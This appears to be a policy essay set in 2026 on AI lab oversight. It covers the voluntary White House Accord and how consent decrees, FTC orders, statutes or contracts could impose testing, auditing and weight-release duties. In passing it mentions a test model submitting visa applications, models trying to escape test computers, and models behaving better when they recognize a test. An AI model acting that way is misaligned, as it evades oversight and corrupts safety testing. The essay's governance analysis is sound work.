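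The Accord calls for four layers of protection at each company. Internal controls should monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use, particularly on cyber, biological and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent board committee receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

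Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The Accord imposes no regulatory requirements or penalties, although it says that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Basu reported that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as evidence that the companies were accepting responsibility. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, also described the commitments as voluntary.

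The companies made few legal concessions, and the government offered little in return. Trump had resisted new AI rules, so the threat of legislation was weak. But the companies had a reason to stay on good terms with the administration, because they knew from June that it could remove a model from the market at short notice.

Five days after the signing, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, to head a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Its other vice chairs were Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, the defense undersecretary who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. The leaders' first action came after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, as Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. They warned all AI companies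 that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes.

Michael is building a system for labs to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks to the government, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force's charter, adopted on October 15, gave it until mid-February to settle how the government should handle AI. The task force commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, but did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. Without a rule requiring labs to report, the system would depend on each lab's willingness to tell the government about its own failures.

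The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the task force and the six companies agreed on those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should "aim" to have held a meeting of its independent board committee. The list names SpaceX instead of xAI, which SpaceX had bought.

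It is too early to judge compliance, because none of the deadlines had passed when the White House published them and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the dates is also a problem, because the AI companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to settle their own minimum standards. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against rules that the company did not write, but the Accord has no common standard for comparing the AI companies. A company with weak standards could therefore receive a better report than one with stricter standards.

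The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards and best practices, which could eventually solve this problem. The labs had sought an antitrust exemption for this kind of coordination. Ferguson's role in the task force reduces only the risk of an FTC case.

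## Whether a decree could impose safety or openness duties on an AI lab

Only the attorneys general of California and Delaware can enforce the terms OpenAI accepted in 2025, and nobody can enforce the White House Accord. A consent decree would be stronger, because a judge can punish a breach as contempt. But a decree settles a lawsuit, so a government would need a plausible claim that the lab had broken the law before it could use one to impose safety or openness duties.

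### What a judge can approve

The leading case on what a consent decree may contain is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Firefighters v. Cleveland* (1986), usually called *Local No. 93* after the firefighters' union in the case. Black and Hispanic firefighters had sued the city of Cleveland for discrimination, and the city agreed to a decree that reserved some promotions for minority candidates. The union objected that the decree could benefit people who had never suffered discrimination. It argued that because federal employment law did not let a judge order such relief after a trial, a judge could not approve it in a settlement either.

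The Court rejected this argument. It reasoned that a decree's obligations come from the parties' agreement, so a limit on what a judge can impose on an unwilling defendant does not restrict what the defendant can accept. A decree may therefore go further than any remedy the plaintiff could have won at trial. But it must resolve a dispute that the court has power to hear, fall within the general scope of the complaint, and further the objectives of the law on which the complaint was based. The parties also cannot agree to anything that violates that law.

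Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (1986) joined the opinion but stressed that its holding was narrow. The case was about employment discrimination, where Congress had strongly encouraged voluntary settlements. But the rule that a decree can grant more than a court could order after a trial is older and broader, and one of the precedents the Court cited was a 1928 decision on an antitrust decree against the meatpacker Swift. A federal antitrust decree must also pass review under the Tunney Act, which directs the judge to consider mainly its effects on competition.

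### Matching the terms to the lawsuit

An openness duty can meet the *Local No. 93* test only if the complaint accuses the lab of shutting out rivals. Sharing technology would then serve the purpose of antitrust law by helping those rivals compete. The appeals court in the Qualcomm case held that the company had no antitrust duty to license rival chipmakers, so a judge might refuse to order an AI lab to share its technology after a trial, but the lab could still accept the duty in a settlement. A duty to publish model weights would be hard to justify in a price-fixing case.

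Finding a plausible exclusion case may be the harder part. A monopolization suit requires monopoly power, and the leading labs compete for the same subscribers. The government might have a better claim against a lab that signed an exclusive contract with a cloud company or bought a competitor.

A safety duty is harder to connect to an antitrust complaint. Testing a model for dangerous abilities does not make the market more competitive, and it may delay a product that customers want. A duty to test would address the harm in the complaint if the government accused the labs of agreeing not to compete on safety, as it accused car makers over smog equipment in the 1960s.

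Subscribers who sued in September 2026 allege nearly the opposite. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and say an agreement to slow development would make their subscriptions less valuable. They date most of the coordination to September 12, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay proposing a slowdown and the leaders of the other three labs publicly agreed. Agreeing with an essay is weaker evidence than a signed plan, so the plaintiffs may struggle to prove a binding agreement. They do not object to a lab slowing down on its own.

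A settlement of that suit would more naturally forbid joint restraint than require it. *Local No. 93* also limits the parties' ability to require joint restraint, because a decree cannot authorize conduct that the Sherman Act prohibits. Whether the Act prohibits a coordinated slowdown is in dispute. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors a similar question, whether a coordinated rollout was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection. Amodei's essay acknowledged the legal problem and suggested that the government mediate the labs' talks "or at least enable" them.

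A decree could also include safety terms as conditions on openness. The order requiring Google to share search data holds recipients to security standards, and a lab ordered to share a model could similarly be required to test it first. Such a term would serve competition indirectly, since few judges would approve the sharing without it.

Consumer protection law offers a more direct route to safety duties. The FTC Act bans deceptive practices as well as unfair methods of competition. If a lab told customers it had tested a model for dangerous abilities when it had not, the FTC could seek an order requiring the tests and an outside check on them. A lab that falsely claimed to be following the White House Accord might also be deceiving its customers, even though the Accord is voluntary. The FTC would have to show that the false claim mattered to customers. It would also have less to offer in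 a settlement than the Justice Department had with AT&T, because a breakup is not the usual remedy for deception.

### Microsoft's technical committee

The closest precedent for an openness duty on a software company is the settlement of the government's case against Microsoft. In 2001 an appeals court held that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly from Netscape's browser and Sun's Java technology, either of which might have become a platform for programs that did not depend on Windows. The court also reversed an order to break up the company, and Microsoft then settled with the Justice Department and nine states.

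The *Final Judgment* (2002) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia required Microsoft to license the communications protocols that Windows computers used to exchange data with Microsoft's own servers. Other companies could then make server software that worked as smoothly with Windows as Microsoft's did. Microsoft could withhold anything that would compromise particular encryption, antivirus or authentication systems, and anything that a government agency lawfully told it not to disclose. It could also refuse some security-related licenses to companies with a history of software piracy.

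The Microsoft judgment created a technical committee of three software experts to check compliance. The plaintiffs chose one, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid them and gave them a permanent office on its campus. They could read its source code, interview its staff and inspect its systems, and they reported to the plaintiffs every six months. They could not speak publicly about their work or testify in court, and their findings were not admissible as evidence, so the government would have to prove any violation independently.

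The committee tested the documentation by trying to build working software from it and reporting every problem. It found so many flaws that Microsoft had to rewrite much of the documentation in 2006. The number of employees working on compliance rose from 10 in July 2003 to 630 in January 2008, according to *Measuring Compliance with Compulsory Licensing Remedies in the American Microsoft Case* (Page and Childers, 2009). Microsoft also cut the royalty to zero. Even so, by February 2008 only 47 companies had taken licenses, and only 16 of them were making products. None had made the general-purpose server software that might have threatened Windows.

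Page and Childers blame the design of the duty. The government had not shown that Microsoft used its protocols to exclude anyone, and most developers could connect to Windows in other ways. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly acknowledged that the licensing term "plainly exceeds the scope of liability" but approved it as a way to protect future competition. She then measured compliance by whether the documentation was complete, accurate and usable. Page (2009), in *Section 2 Symposium*, considered this a demand for perfection and preferred the European standard, under which a monitor asked whether a software project could be based on the documents. Microsoft said it knew of no licensee that had been unable to use the protocols because of flaws in the documentation.

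The five-year judgment lasted eight and a half years, mainly because of this term. Three weeks before it expired, the U.S. Department of Justice (2011) reported that engineers were still fixing known problems in the documentation. The department nevertheless called the judgment a success and the committee "invaluable" in *Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expires May 12* (2011). The department was evaluating its own settlement, but competition did grow in browsers and media players. The terms that stopped Microsoft from punishing computer makers who installed rival software probably deserve more of the credit than the protocol licenses. Page and Childers think Apple and web services did more to challenge Windows than the protocols did.

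The committee worked well as a monitor. Its engineers found problems that Microsoft had missed, because they could try the product instead of relying on the company's description.

### The FTC's outside assessors

The FTC's privacy orders relied much more on the companies' descriptions. Its orders against Google in 2011 and Facebook in 2012 required each company to run a privacy program and hire an independent assessor to review it every two years. Officials said the reviews would be demanding, but Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, found that Google's covered seven vague points, such as whether it had a written program and employees working on it. The assessors started from management's own statements about its controls, so they could confirm that a control existed without asking whether it was the right one.

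The accounting firm PwC concluded in its 2017 review that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness." By then Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm, had harvested the data of 87 million users, according to EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained a redacted copy of the review. EPIC's *Facebook’s 2011 FTC Consent Order* notes that the FTC did not charge Facebook with any violations between 2012 and 2018, despite many complaints. PwC's next report found failings, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*, but by then the scandal was public.

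In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order. The order required the assessor to gather and test evidence itself, instead of relying mainly on management, and let the FTC approve or remove the assessor (FTC, 2019). Facebook also had to create an independent privacy committee on its board. The White House Accord later copied this arrangement for AI safety, but without the penalties.

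The stricter reviews produced more useful information. The new assessor identified several gaps and weaknesses, and in 2023 the FTC accused Facebook of violating both orders. Among other things, it alleged that the company had let app developers access some users' data until mid-2020, after promising in 2018 to cut off that access. *Biden FTC's Regulation Through Consent Decree*, from the center-right American Action Forum, objected that the FTC was relying on a 2021 assessor's report when a newer one was probably due within months.

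The FTC also proposed barring Meta, formerly Facebook, from releasing new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy program had no material gaps. *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from Monetizing Minors’ Data* (2023), a law firm's critique, argued that this would make the assessor "the master of all new launches." A similar condition for safety would be close to requiring an outside auditor to approve each AI model.

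Orders like these must be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court struck down the FTC's data security order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because it was too vague to enforce. The FTC responded by strengthening its orders, according to PubKGroup's *FTC Points to Three Key Changes*. An order that told an AI lab to take "reasonable" safety measures could be struck down for the same reason.

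The type of order also affects how easily the government can punish a breach. Gray explains that the government can fine a company for violating an FTC administrative order if it shows that the violation more likely than not occurred. Proving contempt of a court order normally requires the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence. In recent years the Justice Department has written the lower standard into its antitrust decrees, and a decree with an AI lab would need the same clause.

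### A hypothetical settlement

Suppose the Justice Department sues an AI lab for monopolizing models that write software. It alleges that the lab cut off rival coding tools that depended on its model and signed exclusive contracts with cloud companies. The lab answers that breaking it up would help China. The department drops its demand for a breakup, and in return the lab accepts a decree with five clauses.

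| Clause | What the lab must do |
|---|---|
| Patents | License all its AI patents, free, to any American company |
| Interface access | Sell rivals the use of every model in its own products, on equal terms |
| Weights | Publish the weights of each model a year after release |
| Testing | Give an outside auditor each new model 30 days before release, and hold back any that fails |
| Incident reports | Tell the government about serious safety incidents within 72 hours |

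The patent clause easily fits a complaint about excluding rivals, and the 1956 decree is a clear precedent. Breaches would be simple to detect because any company that could not get a license would complain. But the clause would probably fail because it would change very little.

A lab's advantage lies mostly in its weights, its training data, the computing power it can buy and what its staff know about training. Most of that know-how is unpatented, and a lab can keep it secret for as long as it likes. The patent licenses required by the 1956 decree helped start-ups for which AT&T's patents were an obstacle. A start-up with a license to every AI patent would still have to pay for its own training run.

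A decree can cover more than patents. When AT&T split off its local telephone companies, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia required it to transfer rights to "technical information," which the 1982 decree defined to include trade secrets, designs and employee training. But the recipients had been part of AT&T, and many of their staff already knew how to use the information. An AI lab's rivals would need to hire its people or be taught by them at length, as AT&T's transistor licensees were in 1952.

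### Releasing the weights

The weights clause is much more valuable to rivals, because they could run the model on their own computers. It fits the hypothetical complaint, since the lab could no longer cut them off. Outside researchers could also examine the model directly. Anyone could see whether the lab had published weights, but only a monitor with access to the lab's servers could confirm that they matched the model customers had been using.

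Publishing a model's weights costs less than running the model. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running it requires roughly that much memory on AI chips, or at least eight chips with 141 gigabytes each, and serving millions of customers takes data centers full of such chips. Large cloud companies might therefore benefit more from published weights than start-ups, though start-ups could rent computing power from them.

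The greater difference from patents is that nobody can recall published weights, even if someone discovers a year later that the model can help make a biological weapon. A court can order a patent licensee to stop misusing an invention, but it cannot find every copy of a model that thousands of people have copied, and some of the copies will be in other countries. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the lab can no longer monitor what they do with it.

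The one-year delay is meant to balance these dangers against the benefit to competition. It gives the lab and the government time to find dangerous abilities, but by the time it ends the lab may be selling a much better model. A shorter delay would help rivals more but leave less time for testing. The parties would find it hard to write a decree today that gets this balance right for every future model.

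A safer version would license the weights only to approved rivals with strong security, but each additional holder would still raise the risk of theft. If each holder had a 2 percent chance of having its copy stolen in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft among ten holders would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. The true risk for any company is unknown.

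The government would almost certainly insist on a clause like the one in Microsoft's decree, excusing the lab from disclosing anything that an agency lawfully told it to withhold. The lab would have a strong incentive to seek such an instruction, and it could draft the agency's justification itself, as AT&T did for the Pentagon in 1953. The decree should at least require any such instruction to be in writing, to state the agency's own reasons, and to expire unless the agency renews it.

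### Access through an interface

An interface lets a customer send requests to a model and receive answers without getting the weights. Equal access fits the hypothetical complaint best, because it reverses the alleged conduct. It also conflicts less with security, since the lab can monitor requests and cut off a customer who tries to build a weapon.

The monitor could detect some breaches by buying access anonymously and comparing its speed and quality with what the lab's own products receive. Microsoft's committee shows the value of direct testing. The monitor would also need to see the lab's internal records, because an outsider couldn't tell whether slow answers came from discrimination or from a shortage of chips.

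A decree that required equal prices would have to apply them to the lab's own products as well as to outside companies. Suppose a coding assistant uses $30 worth of requests per customer each month at the lab's published price, and the lab sells its own assistant for $20. A rival that charged $20 would lose $10 a month on every customer before paying any staff, even if the lab charged every outside company the same price. Someone would also have to audit the lab's accounts to check what it charged its own products, and regulators had trouble with this kind of accounting at AT&T.

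The decree would also have to specify whether rivals could use the model's answers to train their own models. Without that right, rivals might remain dependent on the lab indefinitely. Granting it would gradually transfer some of the model's abilities to them, and the lab might invest less in improving a model that rivals could imitate. The 1956 decree avoided a similar problem by letting AT&T charge for its later patents. A lab could charge a reasonable fee for training rights, but the parties would have no obvious market price on which to base it.

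### Testing and incident reports

A clause requiring outside testing fits the hypothetical lawsuit poorly, because the complaint is about exclusion, not safety. A judge might still approve the clause if the lab agreed to it and nobody objected. But a state or a rival could argue that it does nothing for competition, and the lab might later use the same argument when asking the court to end it. The government would have a stronger case for the clause if it had also accused the lab of lying about its tests, or of agreeing with competitors to keep those tests weak.

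The auditor should choose the tests, have full access to the model and be able to report a failure directly to the government. Otherwise the reviews could become like PwC's reviews of Facebook. The decree would also have to allow the auditor's findings as evidence, which the Microsoft judgment did not. It would be obvious if the lab released a model without testing it, but much harder to notice if the lab changed the model after the test, so the decree must define which changes require a new test.

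Some dangers are also too rare to show up in a short test. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 attempts on average. An auditor who tries 1,000 times has about a 37 percent chance of missing it (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). It takes around 3,000 attempts without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. A model might behave better when it recognizes a test, and more attempts would not solve that problem. Testing before release also does not prevent harm while the lab is training the model or using it internally.

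The lab could fully comply with the testing clause and still release a dangerous model. That is a reason to give the auditor some discretion, but LabMD shows that a court can enforce only definite terms. The parties could specify the tests in a technical annex that the auditor updates each year, with the judge settling disagreements. The judge would need expert help to decide which tests a model should pass.

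Incident reports raise the same legal difficulty, although any decree can require reports on compliance with its own terms. A decree could require a report if a stranger used the rivals' interface to steal data. It could require a report of the model trying to escape from a test computer only if the lawsuit also concerned safety. The FTC's 2019 order against Facebook is a useful example. It required a report within 30 days whenever someone compromised the data of 500 or more users, so the company could not decide for itself which incidents were serious enough to report.

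Breaches of this clause are the hardest to detect, because a hidden incident leaves no report to check. The monitor could inspect the lab's logs, interview its staff and compare its reports with complaints from outside victims. Employees who report incidents would need protection from dismissal. The clause could also discourage labs from looking for failures, since a lab that looks harder will have more to report. The decree would therefore have to require logging and monitoring as well.

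### Objections to using a decree

Congress would not have voted on safety or openness duties imposed by a decree. The American Action Forum raised a similar objection to the FTC's proposal for Meta. One reply is that the lab could have gone to trial instead of consenting, but consent under the threat of a breakup is not entirely free, and users, rivals and the public did not consent. The Tunney Act at least lets them comment on a Justice Department decree. The objection is stronger for safety duties than for a duty to deal fairly with rivals the lab has excluded, because decisions about which models are too dangerous to release affect everyone.

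Political favoritism is a more immediate concern. Officials could offer easy terms to a friendly lab and punish one that had criticized them. The HPE settlement and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic make that easy to imagine. A later administration can't simply cancel a decree, though, because the judge in the RCA case held that a decree binds the government as well as the defendant.

A later administration can still neglect to enforce a decree, so having other plaintiffs is important. In the Microsoft case, several states asked for the 2008 extension of the judgment, and Judge Kollar-Kotelly granted it over the Justice Department's opposition. A decree with an AI lab would be more reliable if states could enforce it independently, though they might disagree with the federal government about national security.

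Others fear that safety rules would protect the leading labs from competition. In September 2026, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of labs that asked for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration later called the exemption request "moat-digging," according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it a ruse.

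This criticism has less force against a decree than against a general rule, because a decree binds only the defendant. An audit that costs $20 million a year takes 0.1 percent of the revenue of a lab with $20 billion in sales, but 10 percent for one with $200 million. Under a decree against the larger lab, the smaller one would not have to pay. The danger is that the settlement would leave the large lab intact and give it a government-approved reputation for safety, which might attract cautious customers. A clause giving rivals access would reduce that advantage if it worked, but the protocol licenses in the Microsoft case attracted few users.

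The terms of an AI decree would also become outdated quickly. The parties replaced the 1956 decree because of "technological, economic and regulatory changes," but only after 26 years. By the time Microsoft finished documenting its protocols, much of the competition had moved to the web. Terms that listed particular AI models or tests could be out of date within months.

Courts can modify decrees, and sometimes must when the law changes. In an earlier case that *Local No. 93* discusses, the Supreme Court held that once Congress had legalized union shops, the trial judge should have modified a railroad's decree prohibiting them. Short terms, regular reviews and an annex that experts can update would also help keep a decree up to date. But every review gives the lab a new chance to weaken its duties, perhaps under a friendlier administration. Long-lasting duties are better suited to things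 that change slowly, such as equal treatment of rivals or the auditor's right to inspect.

### Other ways to impose the same duties

A government could seek the same duties by other means, some of which do not require a violation.

| Instrument | What the government needs first | Whom it covers | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent decree | A plausible violation | The defendant | Contempt |
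| Statute | Votes in Congress and, normally, the president's signature | Every lab that meets the definition | Whatever Congress chooses |
| Merger conditions | A deal that threatens competition | The merging companies | Contempt or fines, depending on the agency |
| Procurement contract | Something to buy | The supplier | Lost payments or cancellation |

A statute is the best fit for safety duties. Congress can require every lab above a certain size to test its models and report incidents, without proving that any of them broke the law. It can give an agency the staff to update the tests and give labs a way to appeal. A statute can also bind a lab's competitors, whereas a lab under a decree might lose customers to a competitor that skipped the same tests. The disadvantages are delay and the risk that the largest labs will shape the rules. Congress could also grant labs the antitrust protection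 they want for safety work in exchange for duties that a court can enforce.

Merger review gives the government strong leverage because the companies usually want to close the deal by a certain date. The conditions on United Launch Alliance provided for a Defense Department official with access to the companies' staff and records. But the agencies review a merger for its effect on competition, so a safety duty would be no easier to justify than in a monopolization case. A lab that grows by selling minority stakes, as Anthropic did to Google, may also never make a purchase that gives the government this leverage.

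A procurement contract can include almost any safety requirement related to what the government buys. The military can require outside tests, incident reports and secure storage of the weights before it uses a model. No judge has to approve the terms, and the government does not have to accuse the lab of anything. If a lab falsely certifies that it ran the tests, it can owe triple damages under the False Claims Act, and an employee who knows about the lie can sue on the government's behalf.

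Contract terms would normally cover only the government's version of a model, although a lab might find it cheaper to use the same process for all its customers. The government's leverage is also limited, because a lab with billions of dollars in commercial revenue can do without a contract. The power to require safeguards by contract also lets the government demand their removal, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic.
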